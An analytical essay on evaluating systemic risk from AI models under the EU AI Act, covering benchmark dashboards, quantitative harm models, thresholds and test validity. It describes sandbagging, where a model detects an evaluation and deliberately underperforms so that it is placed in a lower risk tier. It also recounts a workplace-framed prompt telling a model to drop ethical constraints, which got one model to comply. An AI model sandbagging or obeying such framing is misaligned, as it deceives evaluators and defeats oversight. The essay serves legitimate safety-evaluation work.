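*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) goes further and grades models on each of the four risks. Its Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard hosted by EuroSafeAI, scores 18 models from nine companies using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 100, where higher means safer behaviour, and each comes with a letter grade from F− to A+.

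Emmerson and colleagues used the MIT Risk Repository, a database of AI risks, to connect benchmarks to risks through an intermediate layer of harms. For example, a set of requests for help with online fraud could belong to the harm "cybercrime", which in turn belongs to the risk of cyber offence. They added this step because the legal categories are broad, while most benchmarks measure one specific behaviour. It also makes the reasoning easier to check, since a critic can accept that a benchmark measures fraud but deny that fraud is a large-scale, sophisticated cyberattack.

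The number of tests behind each grade varies widely. The dashboard lists eleven under harmful manipulation and only one under loss of control, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as the model's desire for power and its willingness to join other AIs against its human operators. Anthropic's models scored 75.4 and Mistral's 25.2 in the dashboard's worst-case view. Answers to a questionnaire don't show whether a model could escape human control, and they are weak evidence of whether it would try. The dashboard was designed around the Code, but it still has the gap that Prandi and colleagues found in older benchmarks.

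The CBRN grade has a different problem. The dashboard shows three benchmarks for this risk, but the grade counts only two, which both depend on whether the model helps with dangerous requests. The third, WMDP, tests knowledge relevant to making weapons. Emmerson and colleagues leave it out of the grade as one of several "diagnostic" benchmarks that they think don't reflect the risk. Anthropic's and Mistral's models did equally badly on WMDP, with each company's models answering about 92% of the questions correctly in at least one version. Yet Anthropic gets an A− for CBRN risk and Mistral an F, entirely because their models respond differently to harmful requests. Those responses are important, but grading only on them makes the grade closer to a refusal rate than to a measure of danger.

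### Rewording the questions

Emmerson and colleagues scored models only on new versions of the published questions, because the originals may have been in the models' training data. Four kinds of version are short. They reword the request, make it more or less formal, reframe it as a request for steps, or ask the model to reconsider its first answer. A fifth kind places the request in a simulated workplace, with up to 1,000 words of instructions and up to 1,500 words of documents and past conversation.

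In one example, Llama 4 Maverick refused to create an AI that spreads propaganda to undermine feminist movements. It agreed when the same request came from a "lead strategist" at a consulting firm and included meeting notes. The prompt for generating scenarios had forbidden rules about conduct, but the simulated instructions told the model to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints". This version therefore tested whether the model resists an instruction to ignore ethics as well as whether it recognises a harmful request in a realistic setting.

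Users of the dashboard can see a model's average score or its worst-case score. The worst-case score is calculated by taking the model's lowest score across the new versions of each item, then averaging those scores. Every model did worse, with drops of 14.8 to 36.6 points.

| Model | Original questions | Average of new versions | Worst case | Drop from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
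| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 60.3 | 30.8 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B have the same average but are more than 14 points apart in the worst case. Someone who saw only the averages would think them equally safe.

Part of the drop would occur even if wording made no difference. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, at random, however people phrase them. Its average score would be 90%, but its worst-case score, the chance that it refuses all five versions of a request, would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten versions it would be about 35%. Making the original request five times would show how much of the drop comes from chance and how much from rewording.

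For cyber offence or CBRN, the worst case is probably closer to the real danger than the average, because a criminal who gets a refusal can try again. For harms to ordinary users, such as flattery that keeps them talking to a chatbot, the average may be more relevant. A worst-case score can only go down as testers add versions, so it needs to be reported with the number of attempts.

Some of the new versions may no longer test the same thing. A human rater compared 96 of them with the originals and judged that 83% preserved the harm. The figure was 67% for manipulation items, and 50% for simple rewordings of those items. Under worst-case scoring, one bad version can decide the result for an item, so a model may lose points for answering a request that rewording has made harmless.

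### Who grades the answers

Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the responses to items that had no fixed answer. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 over about 12,000 responses. Two people also graded a sample of 95 responses, and each language model agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other (kappa was 0.78 for GPT and 0.79 for Claude, compared with 0.82 between the two people).

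The result is weaker for individual risks. On loss of control, people and models agreed perfectly, but there were only five responses. On manipulation, with 50 responses, the kappa between people and GPT fell to 0.66. Claude refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses, 10 of them about CBRN, which left only five CBRN responses for it to grade.

OpenAI and Anthropic made the two graders, and their models came first and second in the index. There is no particular sign of favouritism, and the agreement with human graders is reassuring. But that comparison covered 95 responses across 18 models, or about five per model, which is too few to detect a slight bias towards a company's own models. Adding a grader from a company outside the index would be an easy way to check for this bias.

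### Choosing a weight for capability

A model that often agrees to help criminals is less dangerous if it can't do much for them. The dashboard therefore lets users combine the safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, both from 0 to 100, and choose how much weight *w* capability gets:

score(*w*) = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*.

At *w* = 0, the result is the safety score. At *w* = 1, it is 100 − *c*, so the least capable model scores highest regardless of its safety score. For values of *w* in between, the result is a weighted geometric mean of the safety score and 100 − *c*.

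In an invented example, Model A behaves well and is highly capable (*s* = 85, *c* = 70), while Model B behaves worse and is less capable (*s* = 60, *c* = 30).

| Weight on capability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 60 |
| 0.29 | about 63 | about 63 |
| 0.5 | about 50 | about 65 |
| 1 | 30 | 70 |

The ranking flips where the two scores are equal:

85^(1−*w*) × 30^*w* = 60^(1−*w*) × 70^*w*.

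Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*w* = ln(85/60) / [ln(85/60) + ln(70/30)] ≈ 0.29.

A user who sets the weight at 0.2 will conclude that A is safer, while one who sets it at 0.4 will conclude that B is. The test results don't determine which user is right. To base the weight on evidence, users would need to know how much more damage a criminal can do with a more capable model, and how often the model's good behaviour prevents that damage.

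The ranking also depends on how the formula combines the two scores. If harm requires a model that both can and will help, it would be natural to multiply capability by the rate of bad behaviour. That gives 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105 for A and 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 for B, so A comes out slightly safer, whereas the dashboard ranks B as safer at *w* = 0.5. A model that never misbehaved would have a risk of zero if the scores were multiplied, but the dashboard would still give it a worse score for being capable. Which method is better is debatable, since no finite test can establish that a model never misbehaves.

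The capability score comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures general ability and can miss that a model is unusually good at hacking. Using a separate capability score for each risk would help, but someone would still have to choose the weight.

Emmerson and colleagues let users adjust the weight, so this choice is visible. A company that reported one combined score could pick the weight that suited its models, so the AI Office would have reason to ask for *s* and *c* separately.

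### A category is not an amount of risk

Even if everyone agreed on the categories and weights, the grades would not show how much risk a model poses, which the Code requires providers to assess. Sorting a test under cyber offence identifies its subject, but a score of 73 could be compatible with either a negligible or a serious chance of attacks on hospitals. Two tests in the same category may not even be comparable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that providers' biological evaluations differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats.

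Even financial supervisors, who have far more data, are cautious about drawing conclusions from risk indicators. The ESRB warns users of its risk dashboard not to rely on the indicators for "any mechanical form of inference". For AI, CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends disclosing the limits of evaluation results instead of presenting scores as complete measures of real-world risk.

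A small survey by Emmerson and colleagues suggests that disclosure may not be enough. They asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that they understood what the score represents, but only 10 did so for understanding what it does not represent. Only 12 gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that the dashboard makes clear that one overall score can't establish that a company is "safe". The participants were a convenience sample reporting on their own understanding, so the real level of confusion could be higher. Letter grades probably don't help, because people are used to treating an A− as a verdict.

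Emmerson and colleagues largely accept the objection. They describe the dashboard as a summary of available evidence, not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance, and don't intend it to certify models or companies as safe. They also expect experts to disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk, and have published their code, mappings and results so others can change them. That is a good answer to complaints about their choice of tests, but rearranging the same benchmarks will not produce an estimate of how likely an attack on a hospital is, or how much damage it would do.

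## From test results to estimates of harm

A company needs a risk model to estimate how likely an attack on a hospital is and how much damage it would do. The risk model describes step by step how the company's AI model could lead to the harm. Measure 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to build risk models with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that the field has no consensus on what the state of the art is.

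One leading proposal comes from SaferAI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start with a specific scenario, such as a criminal gang attacking a certain kind of target. They estimate how many attempts there would be each year without AI, how likely an attempt is to get through each stage, and how much damage a success would do. Experts then estimate how these numbers would change if the gang had a model with a given test score. Multiplying the numbers gives the expected harm per year, which a company or regulator can compare with a limit.

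### A worked example

Suppose the imaginary company has replaced its practice servers with a harder test. In its scenario, a gang breaks into a hospital's network, reaches the clinical systems and shuts them down for ransom. There are 100 attempts a year, and each successful one does €10 million of damage. The company's experts estimate the gang's chance of completing each stage, given that it has completed the previous one.

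| | No AI | Model scoring 20% | Model scoring 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Reach the clinical systems | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Shut them down | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Whole attack succeeds | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Expected harm per year | €10 million | €20 million | €50 million |

For the model scoring 40%, the chance of success is 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.05, and the expected harm is 100 × 0.05 × €10 million = €50 million.

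If the company's limit is €40 million a year, the threshold lies somewhere between the two scores. Assuming that harm rises in a straight line, it is at

20 + 20 × (40 − 20) / (50 − 20) ≈ 33,

or a score of about 33%. If a second panel of experts thinks that the model scoring 40% would give attackers a 9% chance of success, the expected harm at that score is €90 million and the threshold falls to 20 + 20 × 20/70, or about 26%. A model that scores 30% is then acceptable according to the first panel and too dangerous according to the second, although both agree on its score.

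Experts can disagree just as much about the other numbers. For example, a hacking test provides little evidence on how many people will attempt an attack. If the more capable model also attracted more criminals and doubled the number of attempts to 200, the first panel's expected harm would be €100 million and the threshold would be 25%.

The straight line is also a guess. Attackers might get no extra help until models can move from a hospital's office computers to its clinical systems. If models can do this once they score 22%, a threshold of 33% is far too high.

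Expected harm also leaves out how the damage is distributed. Two attacks a year that each cost €10 million have the same expected harm as a 2% annual chance of a €1 billion disaster, but a regulator may be much more worried about the disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

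### What experts made of a benchmark score

Converting a test score into a chance of success is the hardest step to justify. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried it on a single stage of an attack. In their scenario, a gang has used deception to get into a large American company and must now create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put its chance of doing so without AI at 25%.

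The researchers chose five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the gang's chance of success, assuming that the task was the hardest one the gang's AI model could reliably solve. They had 15 minutes to read about each task, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it. The experts worked in two separate groups, and the table shows their revised estimates.

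| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Overall, Murray and colleagues estimated that the models of the time raised the gang's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

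The groups agreed about weak models but not about strong ones. Group A thought many gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought Cybench tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development is messy and few criminals know how to use AI well. Both arguments are reasonable, and a more accurate Cybench score wouldn't settle which is right. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring attackers' success more directly, for example through uplift studies, instead of using more puzzles of the same kind.

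The sample was also tiny. Seven experts finished, but the researchers excluded two who had misread the question, so the published answers for the hardest task come from five people. Their average is 58%, though none of them gave that figure. The agreement within each group isn't very reassuring either, because people influence each other. One member of Group A raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after the discussion. A company that had hired only Group B would have received an estimate of 38%, with no sign that other experts would put it nearly twice as high.

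The strong model in the study was hypothetical in early 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 93% of Cybench by July 2026. An uplift study with a current model could therefore test which group was closer.

### Modelling whole attacks

In December 2025, SaferAI and its partners published models of nine complete attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports expert estimates for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small firm. Of the 43 experts invited, nine agreed to take part. Over two rounds, each considered up to ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For every factor at each level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that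 the true value lay between those two. The researchers then drew values at random from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible harm instead of a single figure.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Some answers were odd. One expert estimated a value three times lower than the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

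This process takes weeks or months, so the researchers used a language model for the other eight attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five fictional cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware attack, where they could compare the two approaches, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded because the method multiplies the factors, and the human experts' estimates of how much AI increases total harm were in some cases more than ten times as high.

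The AI models of 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, ransomware against large firms and espionage by states. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower than those of the baseline estimates, which lowered the average even where it predicted little change. The apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios is therefore partly a product of the method.

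Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that published numbers will help experts pinpoint where they disagree. That seems realistic, since the results already suggest that better data on the number of attackers and the damage they do would help more than another round of guesses about individual stages.

### Factors that move together

Most current risk models treat their factors as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, for example, more criminals will probably try. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their account of the method that they don't model this connection. The estimates can also share errors, because experts who underestimate what the AI can do may set the probability of every stage too low. If each estimate in a three-stage attack is a fifth too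 low, the overall estimate is 0.8³, or about half, of the true chance of success.

Modelling the connections requires many more estimates, because ten factors have 45 possible pairwise connections. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it. SaferAI also uses a simple Bayesian network, but this proposal focuses on how attack and defence interact across the whole system. A factor with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts who struggled with 50 estimates are unlikely to produce good ones for a network that large. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback, such as hospitals improving their defences after a wave of attacks.

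All of these models are difficult to check against reality. In one small test, the SaferAI researchers sent a reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, three of them deliberately false, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it concerns attacks without AI, for which records exist. Jackson and colleagues point out that even the baseline will become harder to establish as criminals adopt AI in ways that outsiders don't notice.

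### Estimates and projects in 2026

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive thresholds that all companies could share. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They used their own assumptions about how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add, and compared the result with $1 billion of damage, a figure from California's law on frontier AI.

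Anterola and colleagues concluded that giving the public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year, even at the low end of the interval. To stay under the Californian limit of $1 billion, a company's restrictions on access would have to cut the added harm to about 1.5% of what public access would cause. Because their estimate of added harm is proportional to the global cost of cybercrime, that percentage would be about 7.5% if the global cost were $100 billion and 0.75% if it were $1 trillion. They call these percentages illustrative and note that the Californian limit applies to a single incident, while their estimate covers a year of attacks.

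Anterola and colleagues write that their proposed threshold would stand even if their harm figures changed. The threshold would require a company to strengthen its safeguards once its model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, given a fixed amount of computation. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while none of the four earlier models in the comparison succeeded.

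They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky attempt does not decide the outcome. With the type of interval they chose, however, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts puts the lower end of a 95% interval at about 0.25%. Requiring it to be above 5% would solve the problem, because a model would then need three successes in ten. They avoided a figure like 5% because somebody would have to defend it. But a limit on harm is supposed to provide that defence, so their harm model contributes less to the result than it first appears to.

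For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

In one of the larger expert surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. These estimates can help a regulator choose which risks to work on first, but a company can't use them to decide whether a test score of 40% is too high, because the experts weren't judging a particular model or test result.

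The risk models and thresholds that the AI Office has commissioned could fill some of this gap. The CBRN consortium has three years for the work, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its members include SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group, a consultancy, will develop the models for sociotechnical risks. If the Office publishes its models, companies can compare their own estimates with them. The Office may have to keep models for weapons confidential, but it could still use them to question a company's assumptions.

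### Limits on harm or limits on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, like the €40 million in the example. A capability threshold limits what a model can do before extra safeguards are necessary, like the score of 33%. The paper recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

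Their main argument for limits on harm is that harm is what society cares about. Limits set in deaths or euros also let a company compare risks. If it instead sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, it may accept far more danger from one than the other without noticing.

Other industries have used such limits for decades. American aviation rules accept a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. For a member of the public, British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. But aviation and nuclear engineers usually know what can fail and have long records of failures, while AI companies lack both.

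The main argument against relying on harm limits is therefore that the estimates are too unreliable. Koessler and colleagues also worry that companies will produce artificially low ones. In the hospital example, a company could argue that a model scoring 40% gives attackers a 4% chance of success instead of 5%. The expected harm at that score would then be exactly €40 million, and the threshold would rise from 33% to 40%. It would be hard to prove the company wrong about one percentage point. They suggest having different people estimate each stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

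SaferAI's researchers put more weight on measuring harm. In their report on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues argue that a company that measures only capabilities can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or show that they are sufficient. This argument is strong because a filter that stops 90% of harmful requests may be enough for one model and far too little for another, and the model's test score alone doesn't show which.

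They also consider expected harm a more concrete basis for consensus than capability, but their own results make this harder to accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Evaluators can easily agree that a model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks, but the two groups in the 2025 pilot gave answers of 38% and over 70% when working from the same information.

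People can agree that a model has crossed a capability threshold without having any reason to think the threshold is in the right place. This is why Koessler and colleagues want to use both capability thresholds and estimates of harm, and later evidence mostly supports their compromise. Estimates of harm are useful for choosing a capability threshold and for questioning one that looks too lenient, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

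Somebody would also have to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so, but the Code leaves it to providers. Copying a limit from another industry would still involve a choice, because those limits vary widely. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a factor of 100,000.

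The limit also has to specify which harm counts. In the example, attacks without AI already cause €10 million of expected harm a year. If the €40 million limit covers only the harm that AI adds, the total is allowed to reach €50 million and the threshold rises from a score of 33% to 40%. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the added harm when AI worsens an existing danger. But they warn that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

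### False precision

The 33% threshold in the example depends on a few experts' guesses, a straight line drawn between two points and a limit that somebody chose. A reader who sees only the final number may mistake it for a measurement and trust it far more than it deserves. By this argument, it would be more honest for a company to say that its model gives attackers "significant" help than to give a number.

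The best reply is that people who use such words have to make the same guesses but don't show them. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It defines "High" capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", but gives no probability. Two people could apply this definition with very different increases in mind and not know that they disagreed.

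Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If damage stays flat, something in the model needs fixing, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to refute. This advantage is smaller in practice. Jackson and colleagues report that estimates of past damage vary widely between sources, and incident counts are little help with rare disasters.

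A company could try to avoid the problem by using broad ranges. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards allow measures in words, in numbers or in between. In the example, a band of €10 million to €100 million would be accurate but useless for the decision, because it would include the €40 million limit as well as the first panel's €50 million and the second panel's €90 million.

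The company would do better to report both panels' estimates and a threshold of "26% to 33%, depending on how much the model helps attackers". A cautious company would then act at 26%. The AI Office could ask why the panels disagree, which it couldn't do if the company had only called the risk "moderate". Where experts have almost no evidence, even a range may mislead, and the company should leave the number out and list the evidence it would need, as Anterola and colleagues did for biological weapons.

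## When a test result is good evidence of risk

Risk models and capability thresholds both start from a test score, so an error in the score carries through to the release decision. Appendix 3 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires model evaluations for the full risk assessment before release to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The quicker tests that companies run at set points during development don't have to meet these standards. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed the same three standards for EU evaluations, plus a fourth called portability.

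### What the three standards require

Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test. The glossary suggests large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and close inspection of what the model did. Suppose the software that scores a hacking test gives credit for a break-in only if the model reports it in a certain format. The model breaks into 26 of 40 practice servers but gets credit for 18, so it scores 45% instead of 65%. If the threshold is 50%, the company puts the model in too low a tier.

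A test result has external validity if people can use it as a proxy for what happens outside the test. Companies can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions and how varied its tasks are. For example, a model might break into 70% of practice servers but fail against most hospitals because their security staff notice it. The company would then put the model in too high a risk tier. It would put the model in too low a tier if the practice servers ran newer software than the hospitals do. Biology tests can also differ from real conditions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, partly because tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments.

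Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Suppose a company reports a score of 45%, but an outside team gets 58% because the company's testers stopped the model after an hour and didn't record this. Nobody can then tell which score to compare with a 50% threshold. But a reproducible result can still be wrong. If faulty scoring software produced the 45%, anyone who reruns the test with that software will get 45% again.

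Publishing a test makes it easier to reproduce, but also makes models more likely to learn the answers in training. Vanschoren notes that the AILuminate safety benchmark mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming. The Code allows a reasonable compromise, in which the company shares its test data and code securely with the AI Office instead of publishing them.

### Eighteen tasks out of forty

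Even a flawless test includes only some of the tasks that it could have included. If a model solves 18 of 40 tasks and the threshold is 50%, its score of 45% is below the threshold, but a different 40 tasks might have given 52%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

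where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows the result for two tests with the same score.

| Result | 95% interval | Rule based on the score | Rule based on the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 40 | 31% to 60% | Below the threshold | Treat the threshold as reached |
| 180 of 400 | 40% to 49.9% | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |

With 40 tasks, the tier depends on which rule the company chooses. With 400, both rules give the same tier, but one more solved task would push the upper end above 50% and make the rules disagree.

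The two rules lead to different mistakes. A model that would solve 55% of all possible tasks of this kind belongs in the higher tier, but on a 40-task test it has about a 21% chance of scoring below 50%, and a rule based on the score would then put it in the lower tier. With 400 tasks, that chance falls to about 2%. The upper-end rule rarely leads to this mistake, but on a 40-task test it puts a model in the lower tier only if the model solves 13 tasks or fewer. A model that would solve only 40% of all possible tasks has about a one-in-five chance of scoring that low, so the company would usually have to add safeguards that the model doesn't need. If failing to safeguard a dangerous model is much worse than adding unneeded safeguards, the upper-end rule is the better choice.

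Running 40 tasks ten times each doesn't give the company the benefit of a 400-task test. Repeated runs show how consistent the model is on those 40 tasks. But if it solves the same 18 every time, the extra 360 attempts don't help predict how it would do on other tasks.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a recent biology benchmark, gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. It graded 20 tasks on 20 to 22 criteria each, about 420 in total. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, with a 95% interval of 34% to 48%. If all the criteria had been independent, the interval would have been about 36% to 46%. It is probably wider because an agent that misunderstands a task tends to fail several of its criteria together. A company that counted each criterion as a separate task would therefore be too confident in its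 result.

### Errors that remain in a larger test

A confidence interval assumes that the test measures the right thing. If it doesn't, adding tasks makes the wrong answer more precise.

A model may have learned the answers to a published test during training. Suppose it remembers the answers to 8 of 40 tasks and solves 10 of the other 32. It scores 45%, but only 31% on the tasks it hasn't seen. In a test of dangerous abilities, this error usually makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The error is more harmful in a safety benchmark, where a model may look safer than it is because it has learned to refuse the published requests but not similar ones. It can also undermine the Code's rule for "similarly safe" models. If the older reference model had seen the questions and the new one hadn't, the new model could be more capable and still score no higher.

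To prevent this, the Code suggests keeping test data separate from training data and respecting "canary strings", unique pieces of text that test makers put in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them. Rewording the questions also helps, although it doesn't prove why a score changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on Emmerson and colleagues' reworded questions, perhaps because it knew the originals or because the new versions were harder to handle safely.

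The best models now solve nearly all of Cybench, so it can still show that a model is weak but can hardly distinguish between the strongest ones. Tests that nearly every model fails are just as uninformative. Scores also depend on how test makers choose and revise the tasks. Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that an AI solver passed too easily, so a score of 41% on their test partly reflects how hard they made it. A threshold of 50% on such a test has no meaning until somebody links it to what people could do with the model.

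**Weak elicitation.** Appendix 3 requires companies to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and to match the tools and setup they expect in real products. Methods include giving the model more computing time, better tools and instructions, and further training. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and companies must provide enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the score.

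The number of attempts a model is allowed can by itself change its risk tier. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported "pass@5" results for some of its CBRN evaluations, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 67% figure is the better indicator if the attacker can tell when an attempt has failed and try again, as a criminal breaking into a server can. The 20% figure is better for a beginner with five different sets of laboratory instructions, who may not know which one is right.

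In the LabBench study, the agents rarely chose the right next experiment, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The score without hints may be a fair guide to how much help a beginner would get from the agents, but an experienced biologist could supply the hints and would get more.

The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, which is often called sandbagging. Suppose a model could solve 60% of 400 tasks but deliberately fails a quarter of those it could solve. It scores 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to just under 50%. Even the cautious rule of assigning the tier by the upper end of the interval would put the model in the wrong tier.

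A model that recognises a test may still perform as well as it can, so recognition alone doesn't invalidate a test of ability. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of propensity. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves at other times. This matters most when assessing the risk of loss of control.

Companies can check for deliberate underperformance by training a model further on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps, or by comparing its results on tasks that look more and less like tests. Reading the model's written reasoning may help, but the Code recommends this only where the reasoning is legible and reflects how the model actually works. The Commission's questions about models becoming harder to monitor are therefore relevant to test results as well as to monitoring after release.

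### A trial with 153 novices

Most biology tests of AI models are done on a computer, but making a weapon requires laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment on whether AI helps beginners with that work.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together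 resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome Hong and colleagues had registered in advance was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
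| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, one fewer person succeeded in the group with AI than in the group without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

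The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% without AI and 27% with it, which was still far too optimistic. At the internet group's success rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

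The secondary results mostly favoured AI. The group with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, the group with AI was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps. Using a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

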